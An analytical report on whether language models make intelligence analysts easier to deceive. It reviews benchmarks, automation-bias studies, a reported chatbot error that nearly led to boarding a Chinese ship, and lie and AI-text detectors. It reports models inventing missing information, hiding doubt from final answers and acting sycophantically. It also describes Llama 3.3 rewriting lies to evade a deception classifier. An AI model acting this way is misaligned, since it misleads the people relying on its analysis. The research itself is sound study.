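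Recall was the share of such questions on which a model abstained, which included admitting uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. It was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. A model's size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored the answers and agreed with human labels in 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

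Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science, and often invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in the final answer, so an analyst who saw only the answer would miss it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on them. Instructions describing when to abstain helped, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions.

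The models in AbstentionBench are also old, but some of its results have held up. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models decline instructions to robots when they should. Models in the GPT-5.4 family abstained less often when they reasoned more, and model size again had little effect.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, both with an option to abstain. One version included the right answer, and the other had a wrong answer in its place. Each model answered each version three times:

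| Model | Abstained, right answer available | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Some recent models therefore abstain often, but whether a model abstains depends much more on which model it is than on whether a right answer is available. The increase in abstention when the right answer was missing was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Even Astra is only about 1.2 times as likely to abstain when the right answer is missing (74.1 / 63.0). Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the answer was missing should raise that estimate only to 54% after Astra abstains.

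That is a little unfair to Astra, because a model that hasn't learned an obscure Arctic finding should reasonably abstain in both versions. When Astra chose an answer, it was right 54% of the time, against 26–38% for the others, which suggests that it declined many questions it would have got wrong. Models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some answers marked correct may be wrong.

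Training a model to abstain more can eliminate many good answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested this with retrieved documents, as an intelligence office would use them. A training method called Trust-Align, which teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents do not state the answer, cut one small model's accuracy from 49.1% to 22.7% and a larger one's from 57.9% to 24.5%. Much of the loss came from declining questions that other models answered correctly. This is a serious problem for an intelligence office because documents seldom state an enemy's plans outright. A model that never gave an estimate would also suit an opponent who only wants to delay a decision.

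### Flooding

Flooding hides a true report among many plausible ones. It increases ambiguity and does not depend on one false story, so the extra reports can contradict one another, and many can be true. An enemy planning to cross a river at one bridge might send engineers to inspect twenty and let the other side's agents report every inspection.

RAG is vulnerable to this because the model reads a fixed number of passages. If one important report and N others match a question about equally well, and the software selects ten, the chance that the model sees the important one is

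10 / (N + 1)

With 19 others, the chance is 50%, and with 199 it is 5%. A research agent can search again with different words, but Zhang and colleagues found that different web searches often return the same pages. Reading fifty passages instead of ten would raise the 5% chance to 25%, but an opponent can also produce more reports. Triage has a similar limit if people can review only a fixed number of items a day.

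A report that survives retrieval can still disappear when the model summarises. If a lone report has a 60% chance of surviving each of three rounds of summarising, it reaches the reader only 22% of the time. A report that differs from most of the others is at particular risk, such as a single report of a field hospital among forty about a routine exercise.

A reviewer could give the reports and the summary to a second model and ask whether anything important is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this kind of check on medical notes. They took accurate notes of consultations and made 293 flawed versions by removing a fact and 202 by adding or altering one. A model then compared each note with the transcript of its consultation. They tested eight designs, which varied in what the model looked for, how it answered and how often it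 was asked.

The model scored the flawed note below the accurate one 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% when a fact was missing (chance is 50%). Real use is harder because there is no accurate note for comparison. The design that best separated the notes flagged 8.3% of those with a missing fact and 6.5% of the accurate ones, so its flags are useless for detecting missing facts.

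Changing the task worked better than rewording the question. When the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, it caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of accurate notes. Doing both steps in one prompt caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. These low detection rates may partly reflect the fact that the eight designs ran without reasoning. A Gemini model with some reasoning caught about 20% of omissions with under 4% false alarms, without listing the facts first. Fox and colleagues' company runs such checks commercially, though the results they report are unfavorable to the standard method.

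People leave out facts too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from public collections and found that every one differed from its transcript in some way that mattered. In one collection, 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies were missing facts.

The way models summarize medical notes is only a partial guide to how they would treat an intelligence report that contradicts the others. A patient's allergy rarely contradicts the rest of the note, whereas a lone report that a brigade has left its barracks would contradict forty that place it there. The contradiction might make a model more likely to mention the report, or more likely to dismiss it as a mistake. Researchers could test this by giving a model forty reports that agree and one that doesn't, varying the size of the majority, and counting how often the summary mentions the dissenting report.

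### Reading more than a person can

Godson and Wirtz asked in 2000 whether more information would leave policymakers better informed or simply confused. Part of the problem then was that nobody could read it all. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official review of the 1998 failure, said the agencies collected far more imagery than they could examine, which left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor" (quoted in Best).

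Language models can reduce that backlog, at least for text. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or 1,500 reports of 500 words each. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than six days to read them. Models are also good at finding a particular item in a very long text. In the usual test, researchers hide an out-of-place sentence in a long document and ask the model about it. Fu and colleagues consider this test essentially solved. An office that gave a model every report on a subject, instead of the ten best matches, would remove the retrieval limit that flooding exploits.

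The hidden sentence in that test is easy to recognise because it is unrelated to the text around it. In a flood of noise, the important report resembles the others, and nobody has told the model what to look for. In AbsenceBench, models also had more trouble finding missing lines in longer texts, especially poems, even when the texts were under 5,000 tokens. A model's ability to find a stated fact in a million tokens is therefore poor evidence that it would notice that something was missing from them.

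A large volume of evidence helps most when concealment leaves small traces that add up, as in Bruce's example of the Soviet command posts, which analysts exposed by comparing years of imagery. A model could make similar comparisons across years of written reports to find, for example, fuel deliveries that do not fit a research laboratory, but it could not make up for evidence that was never collected.

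Even a trace found in time can be reviewed too late. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial history site, the one imagery analyst assigned to Pokhran apparently noticed suspicious activity on the morning of 11 May 1998, six hours before the explosions. He was still waiting for someone to review his findings when India announced the tests.

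## Whether a model makes the human analyst easier to deceive

Deceivers regularly fooled people long before language models existed. The imagery analyst who spotted the activity at Pokhran, for example, had no model, and his warning came too late. A model therefore does harm only if an analyst is deceived more often with it than without it.

### How often deception has worked on people

In *Stratagem* (1969), the best-known attempt to count how often deception produces surprise, Barton Whaley collected more than a hundred battles and operations fought between 1914 and 1968. He found that attackers nearly always achieved surprise when they used deception, and much less often when they did not.

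Those counts probably exaggerate how well deception works, because a successful deception is more likely to enter the historical record. If the enemy ignores a double agent's message, there may be nothing for a historian to find. The success rate among recorded cases is

recorded rate = s × r / [s × r + (1 − s) × f]

where s is the true success rate, r is the share of successes that historians record and f is the share of failures they record. If deception really works 40% of the time, and historians record 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, the recorded rate is 84%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a very high count is compatible with a method that fails more often than it works.

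Estimates also depend on which battles are studied. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30–53% of them, compared with earlier estimates of over 80%. In a sample this small, chance alone could shift the figure by about 15 percentage points either way. Skeffington counted how often armies used deception, not how often it worked. But if earlier writers overestimated its use because they studied famous cases, they may have overestimated its success for the same reason.

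Surprise in battle can also have other causes. Israel might have been surprised in 1973 even without Egyptian deception. A commander who takes the trouble to deceive may also prepare better in other ways.

People are often deceived, but there is no human figure comparable to MisKnow-Agent's 54.7%, because Whaley counted armies that were surprised and MisKnow-Agent counted reports that endorsed a planted conclusion. A fair comparison would give the same documents to analysts and to models.

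### Why a discredited report keeps its influence

Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, explained in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) why analysts find it hard to recover from a deception even after they discover it. He described an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The experimenters told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, whatever their answers, and then admitted that the scores were made up. The participants still believed what the false scores had suggested about their ability.

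Heuer attributes this to how quickly people find causes for what they have been told. One participant attributed her supposed success to having read a novelist who killed himself. When the experimenters withdrew the score, she still had that explanation, which seemed to support the same conclusion.

A German analyst who learned in July 1944 that Garbo worked for the British would have been in a similar position. By then he would have had other reasons to expect a landing at Calais, such as the short crossing and the good roads inland. Garbo's reports might have led him to look for those reasons, but he would still have had them after he stopped trusting Garbo. Heuer adds that an analyst who learns that a source is under enemy control can always argue that the source's information was true anyway, or doubt the report that exposed the source.

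Heuer also described a study of eight experienced horse-racing handicappers, who predicted the results of past races from 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items of information about each horse. Their accuracy did not improve on average, but their confidence rose steadily. A model that lets an analyst draw on 40 reports instead of 5 could likewise raise the analyst's confidence without improving accuracy, especially if one deceiver wrote many of the reports.

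### Novices and GPT-4 on a terrorism exercise

None of the studies cited here gave trained analysts the same deceptive intelligence reports with and without a model. The closest is *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM*, by Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty, which used ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. The task was to work out who was planning what, and the researchers had an answer key of relevant facts and 15 hypotheses.

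GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, worked in two ways. In the open-ended version it developed hypotheses straight from the documents. In the step-by-step version it produced a series of intermediate analyses first. The researchers compared the results with those of untrained crowd workers from an earlier study, who had shared the task among them:

| Method | Facts found | Facts found in full detail | Hypotheses found in full detail |
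|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 17 | 17 | 4 |
| GPT-4, open-ended | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 9 | 5 | 3 |

In the open-ended version, GPT-4 gave four more hypotheses in less detail, for a total of ten. It produced far more of the right hypotheses than the novices did, but far fewer of the facts behind them.

More hypotheses should help against a deception that misleads, since the deceiver needs the analyst to settle on one. But the study counted only hypotheses that matched the answer key, so it is unclear how many wrong ones were also produced. The missing facts would be a serious weakness. The answer key says that one suspect deposits cheques drawn on another's account, and it gives the account number, bank and town. An investigator could ask the bank about those cheques, but one version of the analysis reduced the details to "financial ties", which is hard to check.

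Li and colleagues suggest two ways to divide the work, though they tested neither. People could gather the facts and leave the model to combine them, or the model could write a broad analysis for people to question. If Heuer is right, the second is more vulnerable to deception, because an analyst who starts from the model's account may keep believing it after rejecting the evidence for it. In the first, the analyst reads any planted report in its original form, but people can't gather the facts themselves from an archive too large to read.

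This was a small, preliminary study of an old model. None of the documents were written to mislead the reader, so the study can't show whether GPT-4 would have been easier to deceive than the novices.

### How a fluent draft hides a weak source

Suppose an agent reports that his cousin heard from a guard that tanks had moved to the port. A model might turn this into "Human reporting indicates that armoured units have redeployed to the port." The story was retold three times, by the guard to the cousin, the cousin to the agent and the agent to his case officer. If each retelling has an 80% chance of being accurate, the story has about a 51% chance of arriving intact. The model's draft leaves out this chain, so a reader could take the report for a single eyewitness account.

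People write sentences like this too, but a reviewer can ask the colleague who wrote the draft where the tanks were, and the colleague may remember the bread van. A colleague's good prose is also some evidence that he understood the material. A language model writes equally smoothly about a well-sourced claim and a rumour, so the reviewer can learn almost nothing about the sources from the quality of its writing.

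Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes an analyst who uses a model easier to deceive. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission), which an enemy can exploit by planting documents. It also leads them to miss things the machine didn't flag (errors of omission), which an enemy can exploit through denial.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, and the advice was a simple identification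 rather than a written assessment, but the result suggests that a short training course could increase overreliance.

More recent work used language models. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people spent less and less time checking a model's answers and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Defense One also describes a Princeton study in which a sycophantic chatbot gave people false confidence in what they already believed. Nothing in its account suggests that the participants in either study included military or intelligence staff. Trained analysts might check answers more carefully, but they might also have less time to do it.

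Rare deceptions are especially hard to guard against. If one draft in 500 rests on a planted document and a reviewer reads ten drafts a day, he sees such a draft once every fifty working days on average. The rest of the time, checking the original reports only delays him. He also doesn't find out when he misses a deception, so he has little chance to learn from his mistakes.

### The Chinese ship

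A false conclusion reached in this way nearly led to military action in the spring of 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, revealed that the US military had nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

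The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and included classified signals intelligence and open-source material. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military.

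Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake. CNN had four sources for the move to intercept the ship. According to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air.

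CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, whether the cargo posed any threat, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. One source called the report "entirely false", but without the manifest, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components or misread an ambiguous entry. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst, while most other accounts attribute it to the chatbot. Both can be right, because the chatbot's error became intelligence only when the analyst accepted it. These accounts all derive from CNN, so their agreement doesn't add evidence that the events happened as described.

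The reports describe an error, and none mentions enemy deception. The case is still relevant because the false claim passed the same steps a planted document would have to pass. The model's output supported it, the analyst accepted it, and commanders had begun to act on it.

The final check might not have stopped a deception. Officials compared the report with the underlying intelligence, which did not support it. If an enemy had planted a false manifest, the intelligence would have supported the report, and the same check could have made the officials more confident in it. To detect the deception, they would have had to ask where the manifest came from.

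AI also may not have made this kind of mistake more likely. In 1993 American officials accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Nobody has published how many false reports analysts produce with and without chatbots, so one near miss can't show that the rate has risen. One of CNN's sources said chatbots had invented things elsewhere in the intelligence community too, but gave no number.

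The case provides some testimony about automation bias among real users. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake. This fits Heuer's advice to question one's assumptions, but the evidence is a handful of anonymous opinions. Experience can also mislead, as it misled many of the senior officers who trusted "the concept" in 1973.

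Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, have since cited the near miss in a letter to President Trump. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they asked for a briefing by 11 November 2026 that would cover past incidents with AI chatbots. The briefing might settle some of the open questions, but it would be closed to the public.

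### Where a model adds to the risk

Analysts in separate offices sometimes catch each other's mistakes because they read different things and reason differently. If they all use the same model on the same archive, one planted document can mislead every office at once.

Suppose a deception has a 20% chance of fooling each of five offices. If the offices fail independently, the chance that all five are fooled is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they share a model that always makes them succeed or fail together, the chance is 20%. On average one office is fooled in either case, but with the shared model, no office disagrees when the deception works. A commander who receives five matching assessments may also mistake them for five independent opinions.

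Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article that makes a similar argument about American agencies. The article's example is the meeting of 1 May 2011 at which President Obama's advisers gave different estimates of how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In the article's hypothetical version, an AI system combines their views into a single probability of 63.7%. That figure looks precise but doesn't show who disagreed or why. In a deception, the low estimate may have come from the only adviser who had noticed a problem with the source.

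It is uncertain how far American offices share this weakness. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. The variety makes it less likely that one document will fool every office, but without a shared standard for verification, a report that one office checked lightly can reach another that assumes it was checked thoroughly. That may have happened with the ship, since the report had circulated widely before anyone caught the error.

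Faster drafting also helps the deceiver, because an assessment can go out before contradicting evidence arrives. A second satellite pass or an agent's reply might take two days. If a model cuts drafting from three days to an hour, the assessment could be published first. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said, and some intelligence officials described pressure to publish sooner because AI makes it possible. An office could use the time saved for checking, but commanders who want a faster answer may not allow it.

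The effect of confidence is easier to see with a formula. Let m be the probability that the model endorses a false conclusion, a the probability that the analyst accepts it when the model does, and b the probability that he reaches it when the model doesn't. The chance that the analyst is deceived is

P(deceived) = m × a + (1 − m) × b

The model helps if this is lower than the analyst's chance of being deceived without it. All of the probabilities in the table are invented, except that the 55% is close to MisKnow-Agent's average. Without a model, the analyst would be deceived 30% of the time. In every row, b is 10%:

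| Model endorses the false conclusion (m) | Analyst accepts it (a) | Analyst deceived |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 70% | 43% |
| 55% | 40% | 27% |
| 5% | 70% | 13% |
| 5% | 100% | 15% |
| 90% | 100% | 91% |

An analyst who questions a model's answers can benefit from it even when it is often wrong, and trusting a model completely does little harm if it rarely errs. The last row shows the dangerous case. An analyst may learn to trust a model completely because it does well on ordinary questions, where m is 5%. The deceiver then chooses a recent, well-hidden subject that the model's training did not cover, where m is 90%. In FutureBench, several models adopted false answers about recent events at about that rate.

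Nobody has measured all of these probabilities on the same material. Doing so would require an experiment in which analysts worked on the same staged reports, some of them planted, with and without a model.

### Where a model could help

A model can read reports that no analyst would have had time to open. If some of those reports, such as a clerk's note, contradict the deception story, noticing even one in three of them is better than leaving them all unread.

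A model can also check every date, unit number and place name in every new report against the archive without getting tired. A human analyst would do this only for reports that already seemed important or suspicious. Deception stories often fail on such details, because the deceiver has to keep many false reports consistent with one another and with any true ones the target has. In SafeSearch, GPT-4.1-mini was misled less often when it had to use more of its searches, though in that test the true information was available on the web.

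The model's greatest advantage over Heuer's analyst is probably that it can start again. A person who learns that a source was under enemy control can't forget what that source made him think. An office can delete the source's reports, open a new session and ask the same question, and the model will answer without memory of its earlier conclusion. The office can also run the analysis with and without the source and compare the answers to see how much the conclusion depended on him. Two teams of people would need days to do this, and it would be hard to find a second team that had not heard the first one's view.

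Asking the model again in a new session, without the deceptive source's reports, removes his influence only if the office also deletes everything those reports shaped. They may survive in translations, summaries and old assessments, and a new session that retrieves one of those starts from the same false claim. Deleting the reports also doesn't undo any fine-tuning that used them. The analyst, too, still remembers the first answer when he reads the second.

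Within one session, models are much less likely to start their analysis again. Research agents in HAE-GEO seldom withdrew an invented brand that they had already accepted. An intelligence office therefore has the advantage if it restarts the model, but a successful deception may give it no reason to do so until it is too late.

On this evidence, a model probably makes an analyst easier to deceive when its summary replaces reports he would otherwise have read, and harder to deceive when it reads material he never would have or checks a conclusion he reached on his own. Most offices will use models in both ways, but pressure for speed pushes them towards summaries. One example is the analyst who questioned a chatbot about a ship's manifest and had AI write up the answer.

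The effect also depends on the technique the deceiver uses:

| Technique | Effect on people | Effect on models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening an existing belief | Helped deceivers in 1944 and 1973, though the targets might have erred anyway | Models keep the answers they are surest of, and many shift towards the user's opinion | Moderate for both; no test of models used intelligence reports |
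| One convincing false document | No comparable rate | Over half of reports adopted the conclusion in one test, but a stronger model was misled in under 5% of cases in another | Strong that it can work; weak as a forecast of how often |
| Several sources under one enemy's control | Garbo's invented sub-agents helped to sustain his story | Repetition sways many models; the best discount copies when told that they are copies | Good for copies, poor for coordinated sources |
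| Borrowed authority | Forged letters helped to mislead German officers in 1943 | Many models favour governments and formal papers, and impossible statistics still persuade | Moderate, mostly from older models |
| Conditioning by repeated false alarms | Dulled Israeli warning in 1973 | Could work through an archive full of harmless precedents | Good historical case for people; untested on models |
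| True facts that answer the wrong question | Accurate reports of Egypt's weakness supported the wrong forecast in 1973 | Reduced the accuracy of two research agents by about 9 points and barely affected a third | Moderate for short factual questions; weak for enemy intentions |
| Hiding evidence | Contributed to the surprise at Pokhran in 1998 | Older models often missed deletions even with the full text to compare | Good for deletions; weak for facts that nobody collected |
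| Flooding with plausible reports | More imagery arrived in 1998 than analysts could examine | Models can read far more, but retrieval limits and summaries can still lose the important report | Weak; the closest tests used medical notes and simple deletions |
| Keeping a belief alive after exposure | People hold on to conclusions when the evidence collapses | Agents seldom withdraw within a session; a fresh session can start without the belief | Good for people in experiments; limited for models |

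## Detecting deception and the cost of suspecting honest sources

Starting a model again without a deceiver's reports helps only if the office already suspects them. Suspicion of a report can mean three things: that the document is forged, that its claim is false, or that it belongs to a set of reports that serves a deception story. The answers can differ for the same report:

| Report | Forged? | False claim? | Serves a deception story? |
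|---|---|---|---|
| A fisherman honestly describes dummy landing craft as real ones | No | Yes | Yes |
| A double agent sends a true detail to win trust | No | No | Yes |
| A swindler sells a ministry letter that he wrote himself | Yes | Probably | No |
| A tired sentry miscounts tanks | No | Yes | No |

An office can check for forgery by tracing a document's origin, and for false claims by comparing them with independent evidence. To find a deception story, it has to consider many reports together and ask what they would lead a commander to do and who would benefit.

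*Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004), a study for the American research corporation MITRE, makes a related distinction between local and global deception. A camera may miss a ship because of fog or because the enemy made smoke, and an agent may invent a report because he wants more money or because the enemy controls him. A single photograph or report is not enough to tell which. But a coordinated deception has to produce the same false picture in several channels over several weeks, which fog and greed rarely do.

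### The base-rate problem

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 documents, of which an opponent planted 100. A detector catches 90% of the planted documents and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 90 planted documents and 495 honest ones, so only 15% of its flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

where π is the planted share of the documents, s is the share of planted documents that the detector catches and f is the share of honest documents that it wrongly flags. With s fixed at 90%, the result depends heavily on the other two:

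| Documents examined | Planted share (π) | Honest documents flagged (f) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Whole archive, better detector | 1% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Whole archive, only ten planted documents | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Passages retrieved on a subject the deceiver has targeted | 40% | 5% | 92% |

The last row uses the planted share from the earlier example, in which software selected 15 passages about a landing. A detector is much more useful on such a selection than on the whole archive, because the deceiver has concentrated his documents where the analyst will look. But an office doesn't know the planted share for any subject, so it can't tell which row applies.

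Checking all 585 flags at half an hour each would take one person about 37 working days. Deleting the flagged documents unread would be quicker, but it would remove 5.5 honest documents for every planted one. Deletion makes sense only if a planted document does, on average, more than 5.5 times as much harm as the loss of an honest one. The archive would also still contain the ten planted documents that the detector missed, which might well be the best made.

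### Text written by machines

Detectors of machine-written text have improved quickly. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether language models could tell if a text's prose and its ideas each came from a person or a machine. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o got both right 27% of the time and GPT-5.2 59%, while current frontier models reach 91%. In a set of 9,687 English documents, the current models almost never mistook human writing for a machine's.

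That set excluded all text in other languages because machine translation might have altered it. Similarly, if a model has translated an honest agent's message in an intelligence office's archive, the English version is partly machine-written, and the office would have to test the original. Results for other languages can be much worse. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on Chinese text that models had written, completed or rewritten. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, a detector based on how predictable the text was got only 52–59% of cases right, and several others were close to chance.

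Detectors of machine-written text can also flag honest writers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which one detector flagged 6.8% of human texts before a model lightly edited them and 40.9% afterwards. In another study, detectors wrongly flagged over 60% of English exam essays by non-native speakers. Many agents write in a second language, so they could be wrongly flagged too. But a determined opponent can train a model to evade detection. In one experiment that the paper cites, detectors set to a 1% false-alarm rate caught an average of only 0.1% of such a model's text.

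Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would show only whether a machine wrote a document, which is weak evidence of whether the document is true. Suppose machines wrote 60% of the planted documents in an archive and 30% of the honest ones, since honest clerks use chatbots too. If 1% of the documents were planted, learning that a machine wrote one would raise the chance that it was planted to only about 2%. The detector would also have passed the double agent Garbo's deceptive reports to Germany in the Second World War, because people wrote them.

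### Classifiers for lies

Other software looks for signs of lying in the wording. The theory is that people include more sensory detail and context when they describe something they experienced than when they make it up. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,653 such classifiers with an average accuracy of 74.4%. People relying on intuition do barely better than chance. If a classifier with that average accuracy made errors at the same rate on lies and truths, about 3% of its flags in the archive of 10,000 documents would be right.

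The study's own experiment, published in October 2026, tested how easily rewriting defeats a classifier. The researchers trained one on real and invented personal stories until it was 78% accurate. They then had people and Llama 3.3, an open model, rewrite stories to reverse the classifier's verdict without changing the meaning. Each had up to ten attempts and saw the verdict after every one. In a separate run, Llama simply paraphrased each story once, and its instructions did not mention deception:

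| Rewriter | Lies that then passed as truthful | Truths that then looked like lies |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3, plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

The third row is closer than the second to the position of a real deceiver, who would not normally be able to observe the target's classifier. The last row is more worrying for an intelligence office. Pfründer and colleagues warn that retelling, translating or summarising a lie might hide it as paraphrasing did, though they did not test this. If they are right, an office that has a model translate reports before checking them for deception may itself remove the signs of lying. Paraphrasing made very few truths look like lies, so the harm would mostly be missed deceptions.

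The researchers attacked only stories the classifier had judged correctly and with high confidence, so some of the drop would probably have occurred with any change of wording. They also tested only one classifier, and the stories were about everyday events such as a breakfast with a niece. More fundamentally, the author of a false report may not be lying. The fisherman who saw dummy landing craft is describing a real experience, so even a perfect lie detector would pass him.

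Asking a model whether a document is misleading, as in MisKnow-Agent, can work better, provided that the model can look up the claim.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

None of these detectors examines a set of reports as a whole. Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) does. The analyst scores each item of evidence against every hypothesis and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Stech and Elsässer condense Heuer's eight steps to five:

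1. List the hypotheses and the evidence in a matrix.
2. Judge how likely each hypothesis is in light of the evidence.
3. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
4. Report the conclusion.
5. Name future observations that would show events taking a different course.

They worry that the second step can make an analyst easier to deceive, because it can lead him to ask whether the evidence fits a hypothesis without considering how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. In their example, an analyst detects krypton gas in a country and takes it as a sign of a nuclear weapons programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and a government might release some to frighten its neighbours.

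Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst initially puts the probability of a programme at 20% and would detect krypton 90% of the time if there were one. If he would detect it only 5% of the time without a programme, a detection raises the probability to 82%. If pipelines and bluffing increase that 5% to 60%, a detection raises the probability to only 27%.

Stech and Elsässer therefore make two changes to the method and call the result ACH-CD, for counter-deception. The analyst includes denial and deception among the hypotheses, and estimates how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. The ratio of these two likelihoods shows which items are diagnostic, and so which ones a deceiver would most need to hide or fake.

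### Midway, 1942

In June 1942 a Japanese fleet set out to take Midway, an American-held island in the Pacific, and destroy the American aircraft carriers that Japan expected to come to defend it. American codebreakers and analysts had worked out over 90% of the plan. The American carriers were already waiting near Midway, while radio deception made them seem to be in the south-west Pacific. In the battle that followed, the American force sank four Japanese carriers.

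Stech and Elsässer reconstructed the analysis that the Japanese navy could have done, using three hypotheses that Japanese officers had raised before the battle:

- H1: the Americans would be surprised, and would send their carriers after the invasion.
- H2: the Americans would be surprised, and would not respond.
- H3: the Americans would not be surprised, and would be waiting in ambush.

The Japanese considered these possibilities one at a time and never scored all the evidence against all of them. In a war game in May, someone suggested that American carriers might appear on the fleet's flank, but the umpire's rulings prevented effective planning for it.

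The radio evidence shows what adding deception changes. Japanese listeners heard the carriers' traffic in the south, but Japanese aircraft did not see the carriers there after mid-May. The probabilities here are invented:

| Hypothesis | Radio traffic in the south | No sightings there | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers in the south | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Carriers near Midway, no deception | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
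| Carriers near Midway, false radio traffic | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

An analyst who doesn't consider deception compares only the first two rows, and the evidence favours the south by more than five to one. With the third row included, the same evidence favours Midway with false radio traffic over the south by almost three to one. He still has to judge how likely such a deception was before he saw the evidence.

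Stech and Elsässer scored 18 items of evidence by each method:

| Hypothesis | ACH: for | ACH: against | ACH-CD: for | ACH-CD: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, surprised and responds | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| H2, surprised and stays away | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| H3, ambush | 10 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

By Heuer's rule, plain ACH favours H2, which was wrong. ACH-CD favours H3, the ambush, but by only one item. One of the 18 items is a scout's sighting of the American carriers at 8.20 on the morning of the battle, far too late for the planners to use. Without it, H2 and H3 tie under ACH-CD. Both methods cast doubt on H1, the assumption behind the Japanese plan, but counting items is a crude way to choose between the other hypotheses. Counting also helps a deceiver, because a weak false report counts as much as a strong true one.

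Stech and Elsässer then used a Bayesian network, a model that links hypotheses, events and evidence by probabilities. It gave much clearer results:

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | April | May | 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, surprised and responds | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| H2, surprised and stays away | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| H3, ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |

They chose the starting probabilities and judged the evidence some sixty years later, when they knew the outcome. The evidence needs a combined strength of about 380 to turn odds of 70 to 9 against an ambush into 98 to 2 in its favour. Spread over 18 independent items, that averages only 1.4 each. Hindsight could therefore have produced the 98% by tilting each judgment slightly, so the figures demonstrate the method well but are poor evidence that it would have saved the Japanese carriers.

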